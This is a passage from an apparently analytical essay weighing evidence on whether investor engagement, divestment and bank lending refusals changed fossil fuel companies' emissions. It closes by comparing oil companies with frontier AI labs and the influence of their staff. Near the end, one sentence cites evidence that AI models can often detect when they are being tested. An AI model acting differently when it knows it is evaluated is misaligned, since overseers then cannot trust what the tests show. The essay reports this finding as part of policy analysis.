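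The investors may have picked companies that were about to set targets anyway. Hastreiter thinks this criticism may be too harsh, because coalition members told him in interviews that finding responsive companies is part of the skill. With limited staff, it makes sense to focus on companies that might be persuaded. But the coalition achieved little with the first group, which is the better test because nobody chose those companies for their willingness to listen.

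Companies in which coalition members owned larger stakes did not improve more either. This may be because many later members cared less. The founding members owned slightly more of the hand-picked companies, and Hastreiter suggests that committed early joiners may matter more than the total stake. That would fit the pension fund result, in which three keen funds with tiny stakes had most of the effect. Coalition members were also reluctant to vote against directors, the strongest measure available to them, according to a Reuters review of voting records carried by Hart Energy in 2023.

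Hastreiter's data on carbon intensity end in 2022, but the coalition did not explicitly ask companies to cut emissions until 2023, as he notes in a revised version of his paper from February 2026. He has therefore shown that five years of talks about targets and disclosure did not lower carbon intensity as a by-product, but he has not tested what happens when investors ask directly for emissions cuts. He told the pensions magazine IPE that his work does not show that collective engagement is ineffective.

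### Evidence that the coalition did more

More hopefully, Kevin Chuah of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues (2025) found that the coalition's target companies did reduce their carbon intensity, particularly in countries with more climate laws. They also found signs that the effect spread to other companies through shared directors. Hastreiter objects that Chuah and colleagues compared the targets with companies that may find it easier to decarbonise, divided emissions by revenue, and left out emissions from the fuel that companies sell. Dividing by revenue is misleading for an oil company because a jump in the oil price lowers its measured carbon intensity even if its emissions stay the same.

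The question remains open. The Investor Group on Climate Change's *Does Shareholder Engagement Reduce Emissions?*, a podcast episode about Chuah's research, describes cuts that include emissions from suppliers and customers, which would answer part of the objection. When Hastreiter used a revenue-based measure on a larger sample, his estimate was negative but barely larger than its standard error, so a modest cut like the one Chuah reports could easily have gone undetected.

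*Climate Risk Engagements* (2026), which covers investors' talks with companies about climate more generally, also tends to support Chuah's view. Afterwards, the companies were more likely to adopt science-based targets and disclose climate information, and their emissions intensity fell modestly. Talks about social issues did not have these effects, so the changes probably weren't just due to some companies being more responsive to investors in general. When a company failed to act, investors raised the issue again and also voted against its directors. This is closer to voice as Hirschman described it, because investors backed their requests with a threat.

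The coalition's own figures are weaker evidence. Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026) cites emerging evidence that companies under long-term engagement are moving faster toward emissions goals. The Investor Group on Climate Change reported in 2024 that 65 per cent of target companies had reduced their emissions intensity over the previous year. That figure has no comparison group, so the reductions could be due to cheaper solar panels or new regulation as easily as to shareholder pressure.

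### What a net zero pledge is worth

Engagement has most clearly changed companies' targets, so its effect on emissions depends largely on whether companies with targets then pollute less. Among 1,972 large companies, the number that had pledged to bring their net emissions to zero, mostly by 2050, rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024.

*Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) compared the emissions of companies that had pledged to reach net zero with those of similar companies that had not yet done so. It found no large or immediate cut in emissions after a pledge. Most of its estimates suggest a gradual decline, but they are uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. The study could follow most companies for only two or three years after they pledged, which is a short time for changes as large as rebuilding a steelworks.

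They did find improvement in some of the harder parts of climate management, such as planning for different climate scenarios and setting an internal carbon price, but it often began shortly before the pledge. So pledges seem to reflect changes already under way more than they cause new ones. An investor who wins a pledge from such a company may only be getting a promise to do what managers already planned.

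Norges Bank Investment Management runs the Norwegian government's oil fund, one of the world's largest shareholders. In its *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025), it graded 867 objectives that its staff had set for talks with about 250 companies, and counted 58 per cent as full or partial successes. But that total includes objectives such as telling a company what the fund expects, which required nothing from the company and succeeded 83 per cent of the time. The success rate was 26 per cent when the fund wanted better disclosure and 22 per cent when it wanted a new policy or target.

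Many of those requests were still too recent to judge. Of those with a result, about two-thirds of the disclosure requests had succeeded, compared with only about a third of the requests for a policy or target. The fund also did better with companies it already rated highly on climate. The same pattern appeared at the companies Climate Action 100+ picked by hand.

The fund tested whether its talks made a difference by looking at 59 companies that had no credible net zero target when the talks began. Ten of them (17 per cent) later set one, compared with four (7 per cent) of 59 similar companies the fund had not approached. A difference of six companies could be due to chance. The result also depends heavily on the comparison used. Among companies just below the fund's cut-off for engagement, 16 per cent set targets if the count starts in October 2021, 4 per cent if it starts in January 2023,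 and 2 per cent if it starts in April 2023. The October start is unfair to the fund because it gave these companies longer than most of the engaged ones had. The later starts favour the fund because they leave out companies that had already pledged.

The fund highlights its talks with a North American steel producer. It explained its expectations to the company in September 2023 and spent two months asking for a meeting. A few days before they met, the company announced a net zero target, new interim targets and a detailed transition plan. The fund had already been talking to the company for years, so it may deserve some credit. But companies don't usually write such a plan in two months, and other investors, customers and regulators were presumably asking for one too. The fund had too little data to determine whether its talks reduced any company's emissions.

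### Exxon after the boardroom defeat

Averages can hide occasional dramatic successes, the most famous of which was at ExxonMobil. Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund with about 0.02 per cent of the shares, put up its own candidates for the board in 2021. It argued that Exxon had wasted money on poor projects and had no plan for a world that used less oil. Exxon had just lost more than $22 billion in a year, and other shareholders were receptive. The big Californian pension funds and BlackRock supported the challenge, and Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats that May.

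This shows that a small shareholder can get inside a huge company. The next January, Exxon announced that it aimed to reach net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, a target that excluded emissions from the fuel it sells.

Exxon's oil and gas output went up. In the Permian Basin, the giant shale field in Texas and New Mexico, it produced about 460,000 barrels a day in 2021 and about 1.6 million by mid-2025. Much of the increase came from existing wells that Exxon acquired when it bought a rival, Pioneer Natural Resources, for about $60 billion. But Exxon's own wells also produced more, roughly in line with the growth it had planned before the vote. In late 2025, it cut its planned spending on lower-emission projects by about a third.

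Nobody knows what Exxon would have done under its old board. The new directors may have improved its returns, or stopped some investment that would have been worse for the climate, but they did not visibly turn Exxon away from oil. They had never promised to, and many of the shareholders who voted for them wanted a better-run oil company.

Exxon also became more aggressive towards shareholders who did want less oil. In January 2024 it sued two of them, the investment firm Arjuna Capital and the Dutch campaign group Follow This, over a proposal that it cut emissions faster. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the lawsuit. A judge dismissed the rest of the case that June, after Arjuna promised not to file such a proposal again.

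### BP's retreat

BP went further than any other oil major in promising a costly change. In August 2020 it said it would produce 40 per cent less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019, while spending heavily on renewable energy. A Climate Action 100+ resolution, which BP's board supported and shareholders passed in 2019, had helped lead to this pledge by requiring the company to explain how its strategy fitted the Paris Agreement. Part of the planned cut would have come from selling oilfields to other producers, so world output would have fallen by less than BP's.

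In February 2023, after a year of very high oil prices and record profits, BP reduced the planned cut to 25 per cent. Two years later it dropped the goal. It planned instead to pump slightly more by 2030, raise oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year, and spend more than $5 billion a year less on low-carbon energy than it had previously planned.

By then Elliott Management, an American hedge fund, had built a stake of about 5 per cent and was pressing for higher returns. Its pressure was probably only part of the reason BP changed direction. Reuters had reported in October 2024, four months before Elliott's stake became public, that BP was abandoning the output goal. BP's shares had done worse than its rivals', and managers had their own reasons to change course, but Elliott made it harder for them to settle for a partial change.

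Investors who had supported the old strategy protested. At BP's annual meeting in April 2025, about 24 per cent of votes went against the chairman, Helge Lund, who had already said he would leave. The protest vote was unusually large, but it did not lead BP to restore its planned cut in output.

Disclosure requirements lasted longer. In 2026, BP's shareholders voted to keep its binding climate disclosures, so the company still has to tell investors how its plans relate to climate goals, though those plans now involve more oil and gas.

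### Shell and the limits of patience

The Church of England Pensions Board spent about a decade trying to persuade oil companies to change, and it led Climate Action 100+'s talks with Shell together with the Dutch asset manager Robeco. The talks led to an apparent breakthrough in December 2018, when Shell agreed to set short-term targets for the carbon intensity of the energy it sold, including emissions from customers using that energy, and to link executives' pay to those targets. By 2021 Shell was aiming to cut carbon intensity by 20 per cent by 2030, 45 per cent by 2035 and 100 per cent by 2050. It also expected its oil production to fall by 1 to 2 per cent a year.

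Shell could meet an intensity target without selling less oil, by selling more gas and electricity. It could also cut its own production by selling oil fields, without necessarily reducing the amount of oil extracted from them. In 2021 Shell sold its Permian business to ConocoPhillips for $9.5 billion. In June 2023 it said that it had already achieved its planned reduction in oil output, largely through such sales, and would hold production steady until 2030.

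The Pensions Board announced the same month that it would sell its shares in Shell and in other oil and gas companies that fell short of its climate standards. Hastreiter mentions this as an example of why it's hard to study whether big shareholders get results, because those who fail may leave, and looking only at those who remain makes engagement seem more successful than it was. In March 2024 Shell weakened its 2030 target to 15 to 20 per cent and abandoned its 2035 target.

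Follow This, a group that Exxon had sued, was not part of the talks but had also been asking Shell to do more. It buys shares in oil companies and files resolutions to have them set medium-term targets for all their emissions, including those from the fuel they sell. Support for its resolutions at Shell rose from under 3 per cent in 2016 to about 30 per cent in 2021, then fell to about 19 per cent in 2024. In April 2025 the group paused filing resolutions because too few large investors would back them.

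Winning a vote didn't guarantee much change either. In 2021, 61 per cent of Chevron's shareholders supported a Follow This proposal to reduce emissions from the company's products. Such votes are only advisory in the United States. Chevron responded by setting a target to lower the carbon intensity of its products by just over 5 per cent between 2016 and 2028, which it could meet while selling more oil.

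This route has since narrowed. In November 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot, as Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues (2026) note in *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy*. *Climate Risk Engagements* also found that the political backlash against environmental investing had reduced the number of talks about climate, and several large American asset managers left Climate Action 100+ in 2024.

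### What companies gave and what they took back

The requests that investors made differ mainly in how much they would cost the company, and the results follow that order fairly closely.

| What investors wanted | Cost to the company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting or an explanation | Almost nothing | The Norwegian fund succeeded 60 to 83 per cent of the time |
| More disclosure | Staff time, some embarrassment | Mixed results in the studies; BP's binding disclosures survived |
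| A target for 2035 or 2050 | Little for years | More ambitious targets, mainly at hand-picked companies; Shell dropped its 2035 target |
| Lower emissions from the company's own plants | Some lost output or new equipment | About 3 per cent lower for each point of green ownership |
| Less oil and gas | A large part of future revenue | BP and Shell reversed course; Exxon grew |

The pension fund result is the exception, because lower plant emissions presumably cost something. It also seems to contradict Hastreiter, who found no change in emissions at companies where investors owned far more, but the two studies measure different things. If a power company responds to its green owners by running its plants less, its total emissions fall while its emissions per unit of electricity may stay the same. Kahn and colleagues would count that as an improvement, but Hastreiter's measure would not show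 it. This can't be the whole explanation, since a company that cut back only its dirtiest plants would improve on both measures. The samples probably matter too, because many companies in the pension fund study were not oil producers. A utility can burn less coal and stay in business, while an oil company that sells less oil has to find another business. *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren't Credible, Study Finds* (Insurance Journal, 2025) describes a study that found oil and gas had made the slowest progress of any sector in reducing emissions intensity.

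Investors with small stakes sometimes achieved more than investors with large ones. Engine No. 1 won seats on Exxon's board with 0.02 per cent of the shares, and Elliott pushed BP with 5 per cent, while a coalition with nearly a fifth of the shares won changes to long-term targets. Both hedge funds told other shareholders that they would make money from the changes. Climate investors could make the same argument while oil was cheap and renewable energy looked like the better investment, and BP made its boldest promise in the summer of 2020, when oil demand had collapsed. Once oil prices recovered, keeping that promise meant giving up money, and only a minority of investors wanted BP to do so.

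How long a gain lasted also depended on who could undo it. BP's managers had the power to abandon the output cut without a shareholder vote, and they did. By contrast, under British company law, a binding resolution stays in force until shareholders vote by a three-quarters majority to remove it. Shell tied executives' pay to its targets, but the company could rewrite the targets. Investors who had spent years persuading one chief executive to adopt a better strategy found that the next one could drop it.

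## What divestment changed at fossil fuel companies

An investor who gives up on persuading an oil company, as the Church of England did with Shell, can sell its shares. Divestment might reduce emissions by making it more expensive for the company to raise money, by cutting off new loans if banks also refuse to lend, or by turning the public and legislators against the industry. The best evidence is about bank lending, although campaigners have mostly asked universities and pension funds to sell shares.

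### Why a sold share finds another buyer

When an investor sells a share, the company loses no money, because it was paid when it first issued the share. But the seller may have to accept a lower price to attract a buyer, and this can raise the company's cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require. If a share that pays $10 a year falls from $100 to $95, its buyer earns 10.5 per cent instead of 10, and the company has to offer the same return on any new shares. Fewer of its projects then earn enough to be worth building.

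Selling a company's shares will hardly lower their price if plenty of other people are happy to buy them. By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had divested from companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999) studied whether the boycott affected South African markets or the share prices of American companies operating there. According to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, they found no discernible effect and suggested that the boycott had mostly moved shares from socially responsible investors to more indifferent ones.

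Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The impact of impact investing*, explain why the effect should be so small. In their model it depends on how much of the market's money refuses to hold "dirty" companies, how much of the market those companies make up, and how closely their shares move with everyone else's. A simplified version of the calculation is

extra return on dirty shares = *g*/(1 − *g*) × *b* × (1 − *r*²) × *M*

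Here *g* is the fraction of money whose owners refuse to hold dirty companies' shares, *b* is those companies' share of the market, *r* is the correlation between dirty and clean shares, and *M* is the extra return that shares in general earn over safe bonds. The first term is small when few investors refuse, because the others need to buy only slightly more dirty shares. The term with *r* is small when dirty and clean shares rise and fall together, because someone who swaps clean shares for dirty ones takes on little new risk and needs little extra return for it.

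*Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* (Powell, 2026) cites Berk and van Binsbergen's figures that investors who refuse to hold dirty shares control about 2 per cent of wealth and that the correlation is 0.93. If dirty companies make up a third of the market and *M* is 5 percentage points, the formula gives an extra return of about 0.005 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen's own estimate is 0.0044 percentage points, which would cost a company $44,000 a year on every billion dollars it raised. The cost of capital would rise by a full percentage point only if 84 per cent of investors refused to hold dirty shares.

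They also looked for an effect when companies joined or left indices of socially responsible shares, and detected none. This result only weakly supports the model because, by their own account, such a test has close to an even chance of getting the wrong sign when the true effect is so small.

Other evidence points to a larger effect. In *Climate Capitalists* (2024), Gormsen, Huber and Oh studied the cost of capital that companies think they face. Green and polluting companies reported similar figures until 2016, when sustainable investing took off. Since then, polluting companies' figures have averaged about one percentage point higher, a gap over 200 times what Berk and van Binsbergen estimate. *When Does a Stock Boycott Work?*, a study of the campaign against companies operating in Sudan, found that share prices were lower where campaigning was more intense.

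A manager who believes that capital is expensive will build less even if that is wrong, so the perceived cost of capital matters. But it probably reflects more than divestment. Investors who expect carbon taxes or falling demand for oil will also want a higher return from a polluter, whatever they think of its ethics.

### What dearer capital does to a polluter

Even if divestment does raise the cost of capital, it may make polluters dirtier. That is the argument of Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*. They estimate what they call impact elasticity, which is how much a company's environmental impact changes when its cost of capital changes:

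impact elasticity = change in environmental impact / change in cost of capital

They measure impact by greenhouse gas emissions per million dollars of revenue, and higher emissions count as a worse impact. A company that pollutes more when its cost of capital rises therefore has a negative impact elasticity.

The data cover companies listed in the United States from 2002 to 2020. Each year Hartzmark and Shue label the 20 per cent of companies with the highest emissions per dollar of revenue "brown" and the 20 per cent with the lowest "green". The average brown company emits 1,309 tonnes per million dollars, and the average green one, often an insurer or a healthcare firm, emits five. They count changes in tonnes rather than percentages because a green company that halves its emissions cuts about as many tonnes as a brown company of the same size that reduces its emissions by 0.2 per cent.

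Too little of the variation in companies' financing comes from sustainable investors to study on its own, so Hartzmark and Shue looked at many other things that make capital dearer or cheaper. They assume that companies would respond to divestment in the same way. Hartzmark and Shue (2024), an earlier version of the paper, sets out most of the tests in detail:

- **Share returns.** A company whose shares have done well can raise money more easily. After a 10 per cent return, brown companies cut emissions by about 8 tonnes per million dollars. A company's plans to clean up might themselves raise its share price, so the economists also used the returns of the other companies in its industry, and found a slightly larger effect.
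- **Financial distress.** Brown companies that fell into the worst tenth on measures such as their ability to pay interest increased emissions by roughly 40 to 75 tonnes per million.
- **Implied cost of capital.** This is the rate of return at which a company's forecast cash flows would justify its current share price. When it rose by one percentage point, brown companies emitted 6.2 tonnes more per million.
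- **Demand for dividends.** Investors sometimes develop a taste for shares that pay large dividends, which makes capital cheaper for those companies for reasons unrelated to their factories. In years when this demand was high, brown companies with large dividends cut emissions by 43 tonnes per million more than other brown companies did.

Powell reports that the 2026 version keeps the figure of 6.2 tonnes. It also gives a figure of four to five tonnes when the economists use the cost of debt, or an average of the costs of debt and shares. Another test uses companies that happened to have long-term debt falling due during the credit crisis that began in 2007, when it was hard to refinance. All the tests give results in the same direction. Green companies show no statistically significant response to their cost of capital.

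This happens because a higher cost of capital makes managers favour earlier earnings. Suppose a company can either keep running an old plant that will earn $10 million a year forever, or build a cleaner one that will earn $6 million next year and 4 per cent more each year after that. At a 10 per cent cost of capital, both are worth $100 million. At 11 per cent, the cleaner plant loses more value because more of its earnings lie far in the future. It is then worth $86 million and the old plant $91 million, so the company keeps the old one.

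Hartzmark and Shue give the example of Ørsted, a Danish wind power developer that used to be an oil and gas company. In late 2023 it cancelled two large wind projects off New Jersey, and its head of American operations blamed rising interest rates. They also cite evidence that oil and gas companies in financial distress drill existing fields sooner, even though this lowers their long-run returns.

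Divestment could still do some good if companies cut their emissions to win investors back. Hartzmark and Shue find that sustainable funds have given brown (high-emitting) companies little reason to do so. The funds bought more shares in companies that cut emissions by a large percentage, but not when those companies were brown. A cement maker that spends heavily on cleaner kilns may therefore attract no extra investment from these funds, while an insurer, which emits little to begin with, may attract more by installing efficient lighting.

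The evidence for the direction of the effect is fairly strong, but the effect is small. An extra 6.2 tonnes is more than a green company emits per million dollars, but less than half a per cent of what a brown company emits. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right about the cost of capital, divestment adds only about 0.03 tonnes.

Dividing emissions by revenue is also a problem here, as it was in the research on Climate Action 100+. A fall in the price of oil or cement can both lower a company's share price and raise its ratio of emissions to revenue, even if its emissions don't change. This could explain part of the share-return result but is less likely to explain the dividend result.

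### Cleaning up an industry or shrinking it

The finding that a higher cost of capital makes brown companies dirtier concerns emissions per unit of output. It should worry investors who want a company to make the same amount of cement with less carbon, but those who want less cement made may not mind if each remaining unit is slightly dirtier. Hartzmark and Shue grant that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would shrink any company and eventually close it, which would end its emissions. In an earlier draft (Hartzmark and Shue 2023), they called the usual strategy "counterproductive" for investors who want companies to become greener. In later versions, they say that one effect of the strategy is counterproductive and that other effects may outweigh it.

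If a one-point rise in the cost of capital makes each unit about half a per cent dirtier, total emissions fall only if output drops by more than half a per cent. Powell describes an example from the 2026 version with one brown and one green company, each with sales of $35 billion, and a one-point gap between their costs of capital. If investors avoid the whole dirty industry, its customers have no alternative, so output barely falls and total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes. If investors stay in the industry but favour its cleaner companies, customers can switch, and emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes. Both changes are tiny compared with the brown company's initial emissions of about 46 million tonnes.

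Hartzmark and Shue's argument is strong for cement, which people will keep needing and companies can make more cleanly. It is weaker for oil because it leaves out emissions from burning the fuel, which the world can reduce only by using less oil. They omit these emissions because the data are poor.

Companies can't escape divestment by cleaning up as easily as they can lower a carbon tax, because sustainable funds hold relatively little of even the cleanest companies in dirty industries. The comparison comes from a common argument, described by Chittaro, Piazzesi and colleagues in *Asset Returns as Carbon Taxes*, that a higher cost of capital for dirty companies works like a carbon tax because it steers investment away from them.

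Shrinking one company also does little if another takes over its operations, as happened when Shell sold oilfields. Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu studied toxic chemicals, not carbon, at 1,105 American plants that companies sold between 2000 and 2020, and compared them with similar plants that did not change hands. Powell reports that pollution at the sold plants did not fall, although the sellers' environmental ratings rose sharply. The buyers tended to be companies under less scrutiny.

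### Banks that stopped lending to coal

Refusing a company a loan deprives it of new money, which selling its shares does not. The company may have trouble replacing the loan, because there are fewer large lenders than shareholders, and a bank that has dealt with a company for years knows things about it that a new bank would have to find out. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, cite a research review that found little lasting effect when investors sold publicly traded shares, but some effect on the cost of capital when they withdrew other kinds of finance.

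Green and Vallee (2025), in *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies*, tested this on banks around the world that had promised to stop or limit lending to coal. The policies varied widely in strength, and some had little force, so Green and Vallee scored each one. They combined the scores and the timing of each policy with records of which companies had borrowed from which banks (described in their 2023 draft). This lets them compare coal companies whose usual lenders adopted strict policies with those whose lenders adopted weak ones or none. Coal companies chose their banks years earlier for reasons other than the banks' future climate policies, so a difference that appears after a policy starts is probably due to the policy.

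Companies whose banks stopped financing coal ended up with less finance, and other lenders replaced only a limited part of what they lost. Their coal power stations were more likely to close. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that banks' coal exit policies have reduced emissions from energy production by 0.62 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a little under 2 per cent of the world's annual energy emissions. Green and Vallee's January 2024 draft had put the reduction in coal emissions at one gigatonne.

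This is the clearest case of divestment causing a costly change, because a closed power station earns nothing. The main doubt is whether the strictest banks happened to lend in places where coal was already in trouble. European banks, for example, might have stronger climate policies and more customers facing carbon prices. The comparison reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

Hartzmark and Shue's result is compatible with this one. A coal company that loses its lenders may well put off buying better filters, which makes its electricity dirtier, and then close the plant a few years later, which ends the plant's emissions. Climate investors usually want coal plants to close.

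The success may not carry over to industries other than coal. Green and Vallée note in a 2024 presentation that, in theory, exit policies should raise borrowers' costs if they are widespread enough or if companies have trouble switching to other funding. Coal power stations need large loans, and in many countries gas, wind and solar power can replace them. A large oil company can pay for most of its drilling from its own profits, so losing a few lenders would hurt it much less.

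### Public opinion and legislation

Many campaigners say they never expected to hurt companies financially. In a 2014 lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, Welch argued that even the American sanctions of 1986 seemed to have had no economic effect on South Africa. A student campaigner who attended told the Daily Bruin (2014) that divestment was a political tool, not an economic one. On this view, a university that sells its oil shares tells the public that respectable institutions should not profit from oil, which makes it easier for politicians to regulate the industry.

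The South African case offers some support. Tomorrow's Company's *Response to Why Divestment Fails* draws on a 1989 opinion survey and focus groups among white South Africans. Sanctions had cost the country only about 0.5 per cent of its national income, but the more white people feared being treated as pariahs, the more they were resigned to giving way on apartheid. The writer helped direct the survey, so this account is not independent.

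The survey also cannot separate the effect of divestment from the other pressures on white South Africans, who faced sports boycotts, trade sanctions and an uprising at home. In 1985 American banks refused to renew short-term loans, and the South African government stopped repaying much of its foreign debt. Universities had been divesting for years before Congress passed its sanctions law in 1986, so the campaign plausibly helped pass it. But the law also followed mass protests in the United States and a violent crackdown in South Africa, and Congress might have passed it even if no university had divested.

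The best evidence on fossil fuel divestment concerns its effect on public debate. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman analysed the language of the American climate debate as the writer Bill McKibben and his group 350.org began pressing universities to divest. They found that milder proposals that had been on the margins, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy. The radical demand for divestment seems to have made these proposals look more reasonable, though divestment itself won less support.

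Even so, Congress did not pass a carbon tax. Its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, relied mainly on subsidies for clean energy. The campaign may have helped create the political mood in which that law passed, but so may hotter summers, cheaper solar panels and the result of the 2020 election. No one can observe what would have happened without the campaign. Its political effect could be larger than its effect on share prices, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on coal lending.

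### When voting beats selling

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors who want to change companies should buy shares and use their rights of control. Broccardo and colleagues work out when this is good advice. In their model, each company causes harm *h* to the world unless it pays a cost *d* to become clean. Investors care mostly about their own money, but each puts some weight *λ* on the welfare of others. A *λ* of 0.01 means an investor would give up one cent to give others a dollar of benefit.

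Suppose that *n* shareholders own equal parts of a company and vote on whether to clean it up. Each loses *d*/*n* if it does. A shareholder votes to clean up if

*λ* × [*h* − (1 − 1/*n*) × *d*] > *d*/*n*

The left side is the benefit to the world minus the cost to the other shareholders, weighted by how much she cares about them all. With very many shareholders, her own loss on the right is close to zero, so she votes to clean up whenever *h* is greater than *d* and *λ* is above zero. If most shareholders care even slightly about others, the vote matches what an impartial planner would choose.

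Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million on incineration to avoid about $350 million of harm from a toxic chemical, but did not. An investor with a diversified portfolio worth $500,000 at today's prices would lose 19 cents if such a company paid for incineration. The Bronfman family, which owned about a fifth of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million, and would have voted for incineration only if its *λ* was above about 0.01. There is no evidence that the family took part in the decision. The example shows why a large shareholder can be worse for the environment than thousands of small ones.

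Selling requires much more concern for others. When responsible investors sell, the price of dirty companies falls, which gives some managers a reason to clean up. But the lower price also attracts selfish buyers, who undo part of the effect, so the fraction of companies that become clean is smaller than the fraction of investors who divest. Selling also costs the responsible investor money, because she gives up the more profitable shares. With DuPont's numbers, nobody would divest unless *λ* was above about 0.04, and some companies would stay dirty unless every investor had a *λ* above that level. Divestment can also lead companies to clean up when cleaning up costs more than the harm it prevents.

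The advantage of voting depends on several assumptions. Shareholders must get a binding vote on the question that matters, and somebody must pay to bring it to a vote. Shareholders must care about the cost to other shareholders as well as the harm, or they will vote for clean-ups that cost more than they are worth. Most importantly, a majority must care at all, because voting changes nothing if most investors are purely selfish. In that case, selling shares does at least as well as voting and sometimes better, though it still can't make every company clean.

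Oil companies fail some of these tests. Many climate votes are only advisory, and Follow This never came close to winning a majority at Shell. Many of the shareholders who voted no may have doubted that the proposals would help, so their votes don't prove that they were selfish. But an investor can't count on a majority. The green pension funds whose ownership was associated with lower plant emissions held tiny stakes, so any effect they had did not come from outvoting other shareholders.

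The model also assumes that cleaning up is cheaper than closing down and that a clean company makes as much as a dirty one. That was true of DuPont's incinerator, but not of an oil company that has to sell less oil. Shareholders would have to vote to give up much of the company's future income, and customers would face higher prices or buy from someone else. Caring slightly about others might still be enough to persuade a small investor with shares in many companies, but probably not a fund manager whose clients compare its returns with its rivals' every year.

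Broccardo and colleagues apply their argument about selling shares to customers who refuse to buy from a dirty company and workers who refuse to work for one. In a competitive labour market, purely selfish workers take the jobs that responsible workers refuse, and the company has to pay them somewhat more. As with selling shares, refusing has more effect when few others are willing to step in.

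## How far the fossil fuel evidence applies to AI labs

A model can reasonably treat a worker who refuses a job like an investor who sells a share, but AI labs differ from oil companies in ways that could give insiders more or less influence.

In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared AI labs with fossil fuel companies. He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon worked on capabilities, Greenpeace worked on safety, and everyone went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety really was like that. Two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people who feared AI kept founding labs and investing in them.

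The argument for copying the environmentalists is that people who believe uncontrolled AI could end the world, and that nobody yet knows how to control it, should try to gain time. They could disapprove of friends who take capabilities jobs, and they could lobby for burdensome regulation. Alexander pointed out that regulation had effectively stopped genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States.

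He still opposed turning against the labs, and called the argument for it "pretty slim". He thought a campaign of shame would do most harm to the companies that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would then take the lead, or China would, where American rules don't apply. Using made-up dates, he asked whether we would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He added that the labs funded safety teams, gave them the latest models, and might agree to stopgap measures such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. The safety field also needed to recruit ordinary AI researchers, and a campaign might lead them to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

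Some of these reasons now look weaker. The argument about who leads assumes that a careful lab can build up a lead and later use it for safety work. By early 2023, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander doubted this because several rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months. The made-up dates also matter, since he granted that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of safety research might be worth more than having the right winner. Katja Grace had already disputed his reasons in December 2022, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and thought the safety community's lack of interest in slowing AI was a mistake.

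Alexander has also narrowed his objection about China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. In March 2026 he published *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a pause that America and China would both observe and verify, and the other keeps attacking a pause by America alone.

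His points about access to models and researchers' goodwill hold up better, but they are reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. They don't show that anyone inside changes what a lab does.

### Where the two cases differ

| Feature | Oil companies | Frontier labs | Effect on inside influence at labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | Investors, whose money is easy to replace | Researchers, who are scarce | Stronger |
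| Source of the harm | Some from the company's plants, most from the fuel it sells | Some from poor safeguards, some from the capability it sells | Weaker for requests to slow down |
| Measurement | Tonnes of carbon each year | No agreed unit of risk | More useful, but harder to verify |
| Number of competitors | Dozens of large ones | A handful | Better for joint action, worse for one lab acting alone |
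| Time before decisions become irreversible | Decades | Perhaps a few years | Weaker for newcomers |
| Managers' view of the danger | Played it down in public | Some say they share it | Stronger, but harder to credit to the insider |

The difference that most helps the case for inside influence is that skilled researchers have more power at AI labs than workers do at fossil fuel companies. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's guess that about 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but labs still compete hard for these people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how departures can interrupt research and leave labs repeatedly paying to recruit from the same small group.

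A hard-to-replace researcher who resigns is more like a bank that refuses a coal company a loan than a shareholder who sells, because the lab has to do without her until it finds someone as good. Bank refusals seem to have closed power stations, while selling shares had very little effect. But a researcher who leaves one lab often joins another and speeds that one up instead.

Being scarce gives staff only limited power. The venture capitalist concedes that executives control the enormous training budgets and that probably no single employee can stop a release. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who wants to stop the race to replace human workers, thinks staff have a lot of influence over whether their employer signs a military contract but can't turn it away from its main goal. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely also expects this influence to vanish once AI can do the research. Staff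 should still do better than small shareholders, but if Lovely is right, they may not have long to use their advantage.

The source of the harm matters because a company can fix a harmful by-product more cheaply than it can give up its product. A lab can guard its weights, or train a model to refuse requests about bioweapons, and still sell much the same model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from earlier industries, makes a similar point about seat belts, which save over 8,900 American lives a year without making cars worse at carrying people. But people who fear superintelligence mostly fear capability itself, which is also what customers pay for. Asking a lab for less capability is like asking BP to pump less oil, so such concessions will probably be rare.

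Carbon is much easier to measure than AI risk. InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* traces emissions to individual producers back to 1854, but nobody can trace the chance of an AI catastrophe to individual developers in this way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls existing tests of AI models "nascent and ad hoc", and cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested. It also cites a 2024 index on which major developers averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks.

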